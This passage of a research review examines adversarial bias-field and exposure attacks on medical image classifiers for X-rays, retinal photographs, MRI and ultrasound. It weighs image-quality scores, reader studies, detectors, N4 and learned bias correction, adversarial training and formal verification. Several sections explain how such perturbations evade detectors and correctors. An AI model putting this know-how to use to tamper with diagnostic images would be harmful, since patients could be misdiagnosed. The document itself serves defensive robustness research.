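Jin and colleagues computed attacks on ACT and used them against π₀ on the needle task. The photometric attack still disrupted the robot, but the fixed pattern transferred poorly. The photometric attack adapts to each frame and the fixed pattern cannot, which may explain the difference. They did not test transfer with PGD, the noise attack that does adapt. They also did not include a control with random brightness changes of the same size, so π₀ might have failed under any strong shift in exposure.

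### An experiment that would decide it

On present evidence, the X-ray result is due more to weak noise baselines than to any advantage of smoothness. The retinal result, with BEF barely above the floor, is probably closer to what a truly smooth attack can do at modest strength. A direct test is feasible, and existing studies already contain most of its parts.

A test of whether smooth attacks transfer better than noise would run all the attacks on both X-rays and retinal photographs: AdvSBF's polynomial field, BEF with and without its pyramid, CBEF, and noise. The noise attacks should include momentum and translation-invariant attacks at fixed budgets, an ensemble that leaves out the target, and LatAtk. The networks should include both vision transformers and convolutional networks, all fine-tuned on the medical task, and some targets should be trained on data that wasn't used to train the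 surrogate.

The test would run each attack at several strengths. Doctors who do not know which images are altered would try to pick them out, and two attacks would count as equally strong when the doctors pick out their images equally often. SSIM is unsuitable for matching strengths because it barely changes under a uniform brightness shift that anyone could see.

Shuffling the pixels is a suitable control for noise, but it would turn a smooth field into noise. A better control for a field is to apply it to a different patient's image, which preserves its shape and strength but no longer pairs it with the image it was made for. Fields with random coefficients, scaled to the same strength, would serve as a second control, in case one harmful pattern works on every patient's image.

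The test should count only images that the target classified correctly beforehand, and score each attack by its success rate minus that of its control. It also needs more than the roughly 550 images used for each X-ray figure, because with 550 images a difference between 10% and 14% is only about two standard errors.

Tian's team was right about transfer if the smooth fields still outperform the noise after the controls are subtracted. If the advantage disappears, the networks are simply fragile under uneven brightness.

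## Whether the altered images look real

Tian's and Cheng's teams both accepted weaker attacks in return for realistic images. But "realistic" can mean at least four different things:

- The image looks natural.
- A scanner or camera could have caused the change.
- The image still shows the same disease.
- Neither a doctor nor a program would notice anything wrong.

An altered image can look natural, match a real camera fault or keep the disease visible without doing all three. An overexposed photograph may look natural and match a common camera fault, yet hide the disease. Noise of two grey levels matches no camera fault, but a doctor would probably not notice it.

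The scores the two teams used, SSIM and BRISQUE, are meant to measure how good an image looks, and they provide little evidence about the other three meanings.

### How the two scores treat a slow change

SSIM compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. Marchetto, Eichhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement of image quality metrics with radiological evaluation*, give the formula for a patch as

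$$\frac{(2\mu\mu'+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original patch, μ′ and σ′ are those of the altered patch, and σₓₓ′ is the covariance of the two patches, which measures how closely they vary together. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5.

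For a patch with a mean of 120, the formula gives these scores:

| | Flat patch (σ = 2) | Textured patch (σ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% brighter | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

SSIM therefore falls only slightly under smooth fields but sharply under noise in flat tissue, regardless of how either looks to a viewer. Plain brightening would have to reach about 85% to lower a textured patch's SSIM to 0.7, the best average score that CBEF achieved. Either CBEF nearly doubled the brightness of many photographs, or its kernels caused part of the drop.

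BRISQUE starts by normalizing each pixel against its surroundings, a step it shares with a related score called NIQE. Mattiussi (2026), in *RIQE*, gives the formula as

$$\hat I=\frac{I-\mu}{\sigma+C}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation around the pixel, and NIQE sets C to 1. BRISQUE then summarizes the normalized values, and the products of neighbouring ones, in a set of statistics. A regression model turns these into a score. As Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*, explain, the model learned from distorted photographs that people had rated for quality.

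The normalization cancels most of a smooth field. If a field brightens an area by 10%, both I − μ and σ grow by 10%, and their ratio hardly changes. Noise changes the ratio because it alters each pixel relative to its neighbours.

This explains how CBEF can score badly on SSIM but well on BRISQUE. SSIM compares the altered photograph with the original and penalizes a large change in brightness, while BRISQUE divides out most of that change and detects little grain. Cheng and colleagues take the good BRISQUE scores as proof that the images still satisfy human viewers, even though the change is perceptible. But BRISQUE would give almost the same score to a mildly shaded photograph and a heavily shaded one, as long as few pixels reached white.

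### BRISQUE on medical images

Dohmen and colleagues distorted 100 MRI scans of brains with tumours in eleven ways, at five strengths. They used a reader study with six researchers to make the strengths roughly comparable between distortions. These are the median scores for three of the distortions:

| | SSIM (higher is better) | BRISQUE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias field | 0.96 | 69.5 |
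| Gaussian noise | 0.58 | 43.7 |
| Constant added to every pixel | 0.29 | 62.9 |

Each scan was rescaled to 256 grey levels before BRISQUE was computed. Rescaling removes an added constant, so the score of 62.9 for scans with an added constant should also be roughly the score of an unaltered scan. Compared with that baseline, noise improved the score by about 19 points, while a bias field worsened it by about 7. On brain MRI, noise attacks would therefore score better on BRISQUE than smooth ones.

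The SSIM of 0.29 is low compared with the scores for brightening in the worked example because Dohmen and colleagues added a constant, which also brightens the black background. Adding 20 grey levels to a black patch cuts its SSIM to about 0.02, whereas multiplying leaves the patch black and its SSIM at 1. The black surround of a retinal photograph therefore raises the average SSIM of any purely multiplicative attack.

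Mattiussi found a similar reversal in CT scans. He fitted a model like NIQE to 119 photographs, using NIQE's published settings, and tested it on pairs of scans that differed only in simulated radiation dose (a lower dose means more noise). The model correctly rated the noisier scan as worse in 98.3% of 240 chest pairs, but in none of 240 abdominal pairs. On another set of 1,000 abdominal images, it tended to give better scores to images that five radiologists had rated worse. The model was a refit, not the original NIQE or BRISQUE, but the results show that a score based on photographs can work on one part of the body and fail on another.

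Some evidence supports BRISQUE. *Ves-GAN*, which presents a method for removing noise from CT scans of the heart's arteries, reports that BRISQUE correlated strongly with SSIM on CT images. This correlation is useful only if SSIM matches doctors' judgements. Marchetto and colleagues found that all five scores they tested that use a reference image, including SSIM, agreed with expert ratings of brain scans from 31 healthy volunteers, many of whom had moved their heads on purpose. Scores that need no reference agreed less well, but they did not test BRISQUE. Head movement blurs and duplicates edges, so these results may not carry over to shading.

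All this makes the X-ray scores hard to interpret. AdvSBF scored 28.6 to 29.5 on BRISQUE, and the noise attacks scored 28.4 to 30.8, except for FGSM against ResNet50, which scored 67.0. AdvSBF had the best score against only one of the three networks. Tian and colleagues also report separate runs with the same stated settings, in which AdvSBF scored 1.7 to 2.8 points worse. Those differences are larger than any gap between AdvSBF and the noise attacks in the main comparison, excluding the FGSM outlier.

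The similar scores fit the suspicion that the software stopped at the weakest noise that worked, because noise at the stated budget of 25 grey levels should have changed the local statistics far more. However, Tian and colleagues describe the noise in their sample images as obvious.

### Whether equipment could produce the change

AdvSBF's smooth fields come closest to a real fault, but they can be far more intricate than the heel effect. A second-order polynomial captured most of that effect in Chou's X-ray of a hand, whereas AdvSBF uses warped tenth-degree fields. These can also be much stronger than the shading that remains after standard processing.

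BEF and CBEF look less like real faults, because BEF can make brightness change within a few pixels and CBEF changes more than brightness. But CBEF also tends to overexpose images, which is a real fault that a camera operator might blame on the exposure settings.

Noise can look realistic too, depending on the kind of image. CT scans taken at a lower radiation dose are noisier. Ultrasound images have a natural grain called speckle. It multiplies brightness, as a bias field does, but varies over a few pixels. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, based one attack on speckle and another on the image's frequencies.

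The speckle and frequency attacks target a network that outlines thyroid nodules. The speckle attack multiplies the image by smoothed random grain, concentrated near the network's outline. The frequency attack randomly shifts the waves in a middle band of frequencies. Both try up to 500 versions of an image and keep the most harmful one, without access to the network's weights. For comparison, the researchers ran SimBA, a general-purpose attack that changes one pixel at a time.

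The Dice score measures how well the network's outline overlaps with a radiologist's, with 1 meaning a perfect match. These are averages over 31 nodules:

| Attack | Dice | SSIM | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Speckle | 0.47 | 0.94 | 27% of the intensity range |
| Frequency | 0.65 | 0.82 | 9% |
| SimBA | 0.75 | above 0.99 | 5% |

The speckle attack did the most harm and had a higher SSIM than the frequency attack, even though it changed some pixels three times as much. Its changes were concentrated in one area, and SSIM averages over the whole picture.

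The results probably overstate the threat, because the search picked the most harmful version using the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker would not have. The altered images are also not fully realistic, because natural speckle fills an ultrasound picture and does not gather around the edge of a nodule. Dietrich and McShannon chose settings they considered visually plausible, but report no test in which clinicians looked for the alterations.

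### Whether the image still shows the same disease

If an attack hides the disease, which is a serious possibility with CBEF, the network's new answer may be correct for the altered image. Suppose an exudate, a pale deposit left by leaking blood vessels in the retina, has a pixel value of 220 and the tissue around it has a value of 190. Brightening both by 35% would take them to 297 and 256.5, but the scale ends at 255, so both become pure white and the exudate disappears. Microaneurysms appear as small dark dots, so they would stay visible under stronger overexposure.

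Hidden lesions cannot explain every error, because overexposure is much more likely to erase lesions than to create them. In Cheng and colleagues' opening example, a network grades a healthy retina as moderately diseased after the attack. Reporting upward and downward errors separately would help, since only the downward ones could be due to lost lesions. Having specialists regrade the altered photographs would settle whether lesions were lost.

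Without clipping, a smooth field preserves small lesions because it multiplies a lesion and its surroundings by nearly the same factor, which keeps the ratio between them nearly constant. This may not hold for pneumonia, which often appears as a broad, hazy bright area. A field that brightens part of one lung could resemble that haze, and one that darkens it could hide actual pneumonia. Tian and colleagues' altered X-rays therefore need a second reading by radiologists as much as the retinal photographs do.

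Quality scores cannot replace such a reading, even when based on medical images. Mattiussi also fitted his model to CT scans, and the CT version rated lower-dose scans correctly in almost every pair. He then added noise and faint artificial lesions, four millimetres wide, to 18 abdominal scans and applied denoising filters. At one strength, an edge-preserving filter left 29% of the lesion's signal, yet the model rated the filtered version of every scan as better. Simple smoothing that changed the image by the same amount left 70% of the signal, but the model never rated the smoothed version as better. The same method could show how much of a known lesion remains after CBEF.

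A generative model can also make a realistic attack by redrawing the image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, which creates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The attack compresses an X-ray, adds noise to the compressed version and has the model reconstruct the X-ray from it. The prompt contains an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts how the text encoder represents the prompt until the reconstructed X-ray misleads the diagnostic network, without changing the image generator or the diagnostic network.

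The table compares the bias field attack with three noise attacks. Lower LPIPS and FID scores are better. FID measures how much one set of images differs from another. The last column gives one network's AUC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The network's AUC without an attack was 0.756.

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | AUC of ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.516 | 0.805 | 145.6 | 0.733 |
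| PGD | 0.812 | 0.608 | 86.2 | 0.745 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.849 | 0.240 | 62.6 | 0.689 |
| Diffusion | 0.908 | 0.167 | 51.2 | 0.565 |

The diffusion attack scores best on every measure, but the noise attacks look badly set up. PGD, an iterative noise attack, changed the images considerably but barely affected ResNet, whereas such attacks usually fool a network when the attacker has its weights. The comparison also lacks X-rays reconstructed with an ordinary prompt, so some of the damage may come from the reconstruction itself.

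Pal and colleagues found that a clinician's diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% when the network had to identify many diseases. In the harder task, the attack may therefore have changed the visible disease in about a quarter of the images. Some of the changed readings could also be ordinary inconsistency, since doctors do not always read the same X-ray the same way twice. Pal and colleagues seem to have used only one clinician, and they call for more.

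### Whether a doctor would notice

The eye responds mainly to differences between neighbouring areas, so it is poor at detecting gradual changes in brightness. Vision scientists measure this with striped patterns, counting the cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) in each degree of the visual field. By the usual textbook figures, people are most sensitive at about two to five cycles per degree, where they can detect contrasts of around 0.5%. They need several times as much contrast at 0.2 cycles per degree, and cannot see the stripes beyond about 50 or 60.

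An X-ray displayed 30 centimetres wide and viewed from 60 centimetres covers about 28 degrees of visual angle. A tenth-degree polynomial has at most about five cycles across the image, or less than 0.2 cycles per degree, and a steady slope from one side to the other has about 0.02. The eye is most sensitive to contrast at much higher frequencies. A 10% bias field might be visible on a blank screen, but the broad light and dark areas of a chest X-ray help to hide it.

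The visibility of noise depends on how large its pixels appear on the screen. When an image 224 pixels wide is displayed so that each degree of the viewer's visual field contains eight pixels, the finest noise has four cycles per degree, which is close to the eye's peak sensitivity. In an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide displayed at the same width, the finest noise has about 36 cycles per degree and is much harder to see. Noise can therefore look more conspicuous in sample images enlarged from a network's small input than in a full-size scan.

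How real a noisy image looks also depends on the strength of the noise. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes noise of about five grey levels as invisible on chest X-rays, though the authors judged this only by their own inspection. Cheng's team compared the image quality of smooth changes with that of noise of 16 to 64 grey levels, much more than an attack on a medical network usually needs. The smooth changes looked better than this strong noise, but the comparison doesn't show whether they look better than noise just strong enough to fool the network.

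Reader studies give some idea of how well doctors detect altered images. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into mammograms or remove it. The altered images fooled a diagnostic network in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging specialists labelled 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 altered images beside the originals before labelling 440 new mammograms.

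| Experience | Altered images identified, before → after training | Real images identified, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Neither experience nor training reliably helped readers tell altered images from real ones. After training, the reader with 13 years of experience identified more altered images but recognized fewer real ones, which suggests that she had mostly become more suspicious. All five readers were judging whether each image was real, so a busy doctor with no reason to suspect tampering would probably notice less.

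These results are weak evidence about smooth attacks, because the generative networks were used to change the visible disease. After a successful bias field attack, the disease should still be visible. A doctor who reads the image independently could reject the network's diagnosis even without noticing the shading. The danger is greater where nobody reads the image, or where the network's diagnosis influences the doctor.

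None of these reader studies tested bias field or exposure attacks. Tian and colleagues call their changes imperceptible in most cases, but that is their own judgement.

Two existing study designs could fill the gap. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, but each saw a given exam with a different amount of fine detail removed. Applying bias fields of different strengths instead would show how strong the shading must be to change a diagnosis. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, four radiologists judged whether X-rays were real, knowing the patient's age, sex and main finding but not the proportion of fakes. Repeating this procedure with bias-field images would show how often doctors notice the shading.

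### Whether a program would notice

Early work suggested that software could easily detect noise attacks on medical images. In 2021, Ma and colleagues reported that simple detectors using a network's internal features achieved an AUC above 0.98. However, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) concludes that no satisfactory general-purpose detector exists. It also warns that SSIM and similar scores are of little help without an original image to compare against, which hospitals usually lack.

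Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a detector that adds a little random noise to an image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. The noise should barely change the score of an ordinary image, but should move an attacked one back towards its original class. They tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs with three networks and four noise attacks. On average, it detected 94.8% of attacked images, with false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones.

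That average leaves out attacks that failed to fool the network. In one test on chest X-rays that included those attacks, detection fell to 86.1%. The attacks also stopped as soon as the network's classification changed, so a small disturbance could easily change it back. An attack that continued past that point would be harder to detect. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not test their detector against an attack designed to evade it, though they consider it very hard to evade.

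The detector would probably miss many smooth fields. Its inventors say that random noise masks the attacker's pattern, which works when that pattern is weak and fine. They added noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the intensity range. Averaged over a block of 32 by 32 pixels, the noise shrinks to about 0.1% of the range, while a 10% field still changes mid-grey tissue by 5% of the range. A network that responds to broad areas would therefore still respond to the field. The inventors acknowledge a similar weakness against attacks that add whole patches to an image.

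Filters that remove noise have the same limitation. In the ultrasound study, blurring and median filtering raised the Dice score under the speckle attack from 0.47 to 0.57, but made no statistically significant difference under the frequency attack. Under the diffusion attack, smoothing raised the AUC of one of Pal and colleagues' networks only from 0.444 to 0.458. A bias field is already smooth, so blurring would leave it almost unchanged.

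A detector for smooth attacks could add small random bias fields to a scan, instead of random noise, and check for unusually large changes in the network's output. It might raise false alarms on scans with natural shading, especially if the network handles uneven brightness poorly. The idea would be simple to test, because Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's X-rays appear to come from the same collection of children's images that Tian's team attacked.

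## Correcting bias fields and training on them in MRI

Developers can defend a network against uneven brightness by training it on shaded images or by removing the shading before the image reaches it. Most of the evidence on both defenses comes from MRI, and most of it concerns segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ or tissue instead of naming a disease. The results therefore apply only loosely to the X-ray and retinal classifiers that Tian's and Cheng's teams attacked.

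### Training on the most harmful field

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, search for harmful bias fields in order to train on them. For each scan, their method goes through these steps:

1. Lay a grid of 4 × 4 control points over the image and give each point a random value on the logarithmic scale.
2. Draw a smooth surface from the 16 values with cubic B-splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined without kinks. Take the exponential of the surface, which gives every pixel a positive brightness factor.
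3. Multiply the image by these factors, run the network on both versions, and measure how much the two outlines disagree.
4. Move the 16 values one step in the direction that increases the disagreement. Rescale the new field so that no factor differs from 1 by more than 0.3.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the disagreement under the new field, along with its ordinary error on labelled scans.

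The search and the training pull in opposite directions:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_c\; D\big(f_\theta(I),\,f_\theta(I\times\Phi(c))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\Phi(c)-1|\le 0.3$$

Here f is the network with weights θ, I is the image, c is the set of control values and Φ is the field. One term of the disagreement D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities at each pixel, and the other compares the edges of the two outlines.

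The search must start from a random field because a flat one produces no disagreement. D is then at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction. A single step is enough because it is large. Its length is 1, so if it moved all 16 values equally, each would change by 0.25, which would brighten the image by 28% or darken it by 22%.

AdvSBF needs a label because it raises the loss for the correct diagnosis. Chen's search instead compares the network's predictions on the shaded and unshaded scans, so training can also use unlabelled scans. However, a network that makes the same wrong prediction on both scans also satisfies this part of the training, and only the labelled scans correct that error.

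These fields are even simpler than AdvSBF's, with 16 settings instead of at least 66. For Chen's 128 × 128 pixel images, the random-subspace rule gives √(16,384/16) = 32, so the smallest harmful field would be about 32 times as large as the smallest harmful noise. Weaker fields can still help training, because a field only has to shift the outline a little to be informative.

### What the heart scans showed

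The scans came from a public collection of cardiac MRI from 100 people, and the task was to outline the muscle of the left ventricle. Chen and colleagues gave the network labelled scans from only one or three people. They trained it five times, using labelled scans from different people each time, and tested it on scans from 20 others.

Ordinary augmentation consisted of random shifts, rotations, stretches and changes in brightness and contrast. Mixup blends pairs of images. The noise method, virtual adversarial training, uses the same kind of consistency training with additive noise. The Dice scores in the table measure overlap with an expert's outline.

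| Training | 1 labelled person | 3 labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.293 | 0.544 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.560 | 0.796 |
| Ordinary + Mixup | 0.575 | 0.801 |
| Ordinary + adversarial noise | 0.570 | 0.811 |
| Ordinary + adversarial bias fields | 0.650 | 0.826 |
| The same with noise, plus 25 unlabelled people | 0.625 | 0.826 |
| The same with bias fields, plus 25 unlabelled people | 0.692 | 0.830 |

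Ordinary augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. With labelled data from only one person, bias fields add a useful further gain, much larger than the gain from noise. With labelled data from three people and the unlabelled scans, their advantage over noise shrinks to 0.004.

In a second experiment, the network learned from 14 healthy people and was tested on 84 people, 80 of whom had one of four heart conditions. Ordinary augmentation scored 0.841, adversarial noise 0.853 and adversarial bias fields 0.868. But this comparison changes two things at once, because the noise method used only the KL term while the bias field method also used the edge term. The supplement separates them:

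| Training | KL term only | KL and edge terms |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| Random bias fields | not reported | 0.852 |
| Adversarial bias fields | 0.859 | 0.868 |

When both methods use the same disagreement measure, bias fields outperform noise by 0.006 or 0.012 instead of 0.015. Random bias fields do no better than adversarial noise, so searching for adversarial bias fields matters as well as their smoothness.

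Chen and colleagues had already run N4, the standard program for removing bias fields, on all their scans, so these results show gains in accuracy on scans with little shading left and do not establish resistance to shading. Chen and colleagues suggest that varied brightness pushes the network to rely on shape instead of texture. That would explain the better outlines of diseased hearts, though the scores alone cannot confirm it.

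### Combining fields with noise and deformation

In 2022 the team extended the method to chains of changes. For each image, the program includes each of four changes with probability one half: noise, a bias field, a simple movement (shifting, rotating or scaling) and a smooth deformation of the anatomy. It puts them in random order and takes one gradient step on all their settings together. If the chain moved or deformed the image, the program reverses those changes in the predicted outline before comparing it with the original outline. The bias field keeps its 16 control points and its cap of 0.3.

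The extension also tested each change alone, using labelled scans from three people for each organ and some unlabelled scans. "Searched" means the program took the gradient step.

| Change | Heart, random | Heart, searched | Prostate, random | Prostate, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.588 | 0.621 |
| Bias field | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.609 | 0.612 |
| Movement | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
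| Deformation | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.610 | 0.641 |
| Chain | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.627 | 0.649 |

Searched bias fields scored about 0.01 higher than searched noise on the heart and about 0.01 lower on the prostate. The prostate test set had only six people, so neither difference means much. The advantage of smooth changes over noise found in 2020 seems limited to one organ and very few labels. Deformation did better than either on both organs, which makes sense if the network's main problem is that it has seen too few body shapes.

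### Later tests of bias field training

*Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) tested adversarial bias fields on a harder problem, where training and test images came from different scanners or different kinds of scan. The scores are Dice scores out of 100.

| Training | Abdomen, CT to MRI | Heart, one MRI sequence to another | Prostate, between six centres |
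|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 77.3 | 76.0 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial bias fields | 80.2 | 79.6 | 62.0 |
| Cutout (removes random patches) | 80.1 | 78.9 | 66.6 |
| Random convolution | 80.7 | 83.7 | 57.7 |
| The paper's own method | 86.3 | 85.0 | 70.4 |

Bias fields helped in all three settings, but Cutout, which involves no search, did about as well in two and better in the third. The paper's own method passes each image through small networks with random weights, which change how bright each tissue is, then blends two of the results using a smooth random map. The map varies about as slowly as one of Chen's fields, with control points a quarter of the image apart, but it mixes two different contrasts instead of brightening and darkening one. A tissue that is darker than its neighbour in CT can be brighter in MRI, and a slowly varying field cannot reverse that order.

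*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Single-source Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) also reports results for the reverse directions. From MRI to CT, adversarial bias fields scored 64.8 and random convolution scored 76.6. With the two heart sequences swapped, they scored 86.3 and 87.2, respectively.

Recent training pipelines routinely include random bias fields. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) applies bias fields and eight other kinds of change, each with a probability of 0.33. *SIAM* (2026), a method for segmenting the head and brain, adds bias fields to synthetic scans together with motion artefacts and noise. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) recommends applying the field before the noise, because a field applied afterwards would make the noise stronger in some places than in others. Because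 these pipelines combine so many changes, the accuracy of their networks reveals little about the effect of bias fields. A table in *Keep the Core* (2025), on brain MRI, compares single augmentations, and Cutout beats bias fields on eleven of its twelve scores.

The closest evidence for diagnosis concerns contrast. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tested classifiers of chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, and found that networks trained only against noise attacks remained sensitive to a shift in contrast. This agrees with Yin's finding that such training can make fog more harmful. It also means a hospital cannot rely on noise training to protect against changes in brightness.

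Their own method trains on the attacked image and also rewards the network for giving the same answer to the original, contrast-altered and attacked versions. On X-rays it coped with both problems, but its accuracy under strong noise was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with pure noise training. On ultrasound it also lost some accuracy on unaltered images. However, the test used the same kind of contrast shifts as training, and these affected the whole image evenly. A network trained this way might still fail on a field that brightens one lung and darkens the other. Only certified training aims to prove that no such field can make the network fail.

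### How N4 removes a field

N4, published in 2010, starts from the histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness. In a clean brain scan, each main tissue forms a fairly narrow peak. A bias field widens the peaks, and N4 searches for the smooth field whose removal narrows them again.

It works on the logarithmic scale and repeats one update:

$$\hat u^{\,n}=\hat u^{\,n-1}-S\big\{\hat u^{\,n-1}-E[u\mid \hat u^{\,n-1}]\big\}$$

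Here û is the current estimate of the clean log-image, E is the value each pixel would most plausibly have if the peaks were sharper, and S fits a smooth B-spline surface to the differences. Suppose white matter has a true value of 100 but appears as 110 on the right of the scan and 90 on the left. The sharpened histogram peaks at 100, so the log differences are about +0.095 and −0.105. The spline fits a slope across the image to these differences. Subtracting that slope from the log-image divides the field out of the original image and brings both sides back to 100. N4 then repeats the fit with a finer grid of control points.

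The method fails when anatomy itself varies slowly, or when tissues do not form clear peaks. Zhu, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *VHU-Net*, show both problems in body scans. They measure unevenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of brightness within an organ as a percentage of its mean. In T1-weighted abdominal scans, where fat and other tissues overlap in brightness, N4 lowered it only from 27.9% to 27.3%. In one set of prostate scans, N4 made the organ less even, raising the coefficient from 32.6% to 33.8%.

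Correction may also matter less to a network than to a human reader. *A Contrast Augmentation Approach to Improve Multi-Scanner Generalization in MRI* (Meyer, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to outline brain structures in scans from many scanners. The median Dice score was 0.919 with N4 correction and 0.910 without it. White and grey matter scored higher without N4, while the hippocampus scored lower. The reference outlines came from a commercial program, so small differences may partly reflect how that program handles shading.

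Their contrast augmentation, however, depended on N4 correction. The augmentation sorts pixels into three tissues by brightness and randomly changes the brightness of each tissue. It raised the score from 0.919 to 0.928 on corrected scans but lowered it from 0.910 to 0.895 on uncorrected ones, because shading causes some pixels to be assigned to the wrong tissue. A hospital that skips correction to save time could therefore find that this augmentation makes its model worse.

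### What learned correctors add

VHU-Net's clearest advantage over N4 is speed. It took about one second per volume on abdominal scans, while N4 took 21. VHU-Net breaks the image's features into coarse and fine patterns, suppresses the fine ones and predicts the bias field from the rest. On T2-weighted abdominal scans, it reduced the coefficient of variation from 46.1 to 41.6, while N4 reduced it to 44.8, even though VHU-Net's training targets were images corrected by N4. On simulated fields, the correlation between the estimated and true field was 0.987 for VHU-Net and 0.958 for N4.

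A lower coefficient of variation is not always better, since a corrector that erased real differences within an organ would also lower it. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by testing the network on ten scans that a radiologist had judged free of shading. The network changed the scans' average coefficient by less than 1%, so it does not seem to correct for bias fields that are absent from ordinary clean scans.

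*A bias field correction workflow based on generative adversarial network* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a safeguard against detail invented by the network. Yang and Yang use the network's corrected image only to estimate a smooth field. They blur both the original and the corrected image and divide one by the other to get this field. They then multiply the original by the field, so all the fine detail in the result comes from the original scan.

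The network was trained on a single head scan shaded in 19 ways, and the workflow was then tested on abdominal scans of 12 patients, which had strong shading from a low-field scanner. The mean Dice score for fat rose from 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.71 for N4, an older method. N4 did better in four of the 12 patients.

*Structure and Smoothness Constrained Dual Networks for MR Bias Field Correction* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no clean images. One network sorts pixels into tissue groups while another estimates the bias field, and each supplies training targets for the other. Peer reviewers objected that the number of groups had to be set by hand and that the tests included no scans with visible disease.

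### Whether correction would undo an attack

N4 should remove much of one of Chen's adversarial fields, because the fields it estimates and Chen's fields are both smooth splines on the logarithmic scale and can take nearly the same shapes. Partial removal would also help. If N4 reduced a 20% field to 4%, the linear estimate of the attacker's gain would fall to about a fifth of its original value. However, Chen and colleagues ran N4 only before adding their fields, so their experiments did not test whether it removes them.

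Correction is less likely to work against the other attacks. An X-ray pixel combines all the tissue along the beam's path, so tissues do not form the separate intensity peaks that N4 needs, and N4 could remove the broad brightness of the heart as if it were shading. BEF's exposure changes can vary too quickly across the image for a coarse spline to fit, and dividing by a field cannot reverse CBEF's blurring or shifting.

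An attacker who knew about the correction could also search for a field that it doesn't remove, by computing the gradient through the corrector and the diagnostic network together. N4's repeated fitting makes this gradient awkward to compute, but Yang and Yang describe a network, DeepN4, that closely reproduces N4's results on brain scans. An attacker could use DeepN4 as a surrogate for N4.

Learned correctors are neural networks, so additive noise may fool them too. A little noise could make the corrector estimate the wrong field and add shading to a clean scan. Yang and Yang's blurring would keep the attacker from adding false detail this way, but the attacker could still cause a smooth, wrong field, which is enough for a bias field attack.

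The published tests of these correctors used natural shading or simulated fields that were not designed to mislead a network. The missing MRI experiment would take little new work. It would add Chen's adversarial fields to the test scans, run N4 and the learned correctors, and measure how much of the lost Dice score they recover. A second experiment should let the attacker search for fields that still mislead the network after correction, because a defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it gives a hospital little protection.

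## Formal proofs of robustness to smooth intensity changes

When one attack fails to fool a network, another might still succeed. AdvSBF left more than 60% of its X-rays correctly classified even with full access to the network, but more steps or a different starting point might have fooled the network on many of them. Formal verification can rule out such attacks by proving that no change in a stated set alters a given network's classification of a given image.

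A verification run ends in a proof of robustness, a counterexample (a change that alters the classifier's answer) or no decision. Only the proofs count towards certified robustness.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, point out that a network that passes a test at one level of haze could still fail in thinner haze, whereas a proof covers every level up to the limit. In practice the difference can be small. When they searched for the thinnest haze that fooled two traffic-sign networks on 30 images, testing and verification gave the same level for every image. But haze of this kind has only one setting, while trying ten values for each coefficient of a 16-coefficient bias field would take 10¹⁶ runs, which is far too many. Proofs are therefore more valuable for bias fields than for haze.

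### Turning a bias field into a network layer

Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, found a way to use existing verifiers, which were built for noise, on bias fields. They describe the field with a polynomial. In an image of n by m pixels, the pixel in row i and column j becomes

$$x'_{ij}=x_{ij}\sum_{t=0}^{3}\sum_{g=0}^{3}a_{tg}\,(i/n)^t\,(j/m)^g$$

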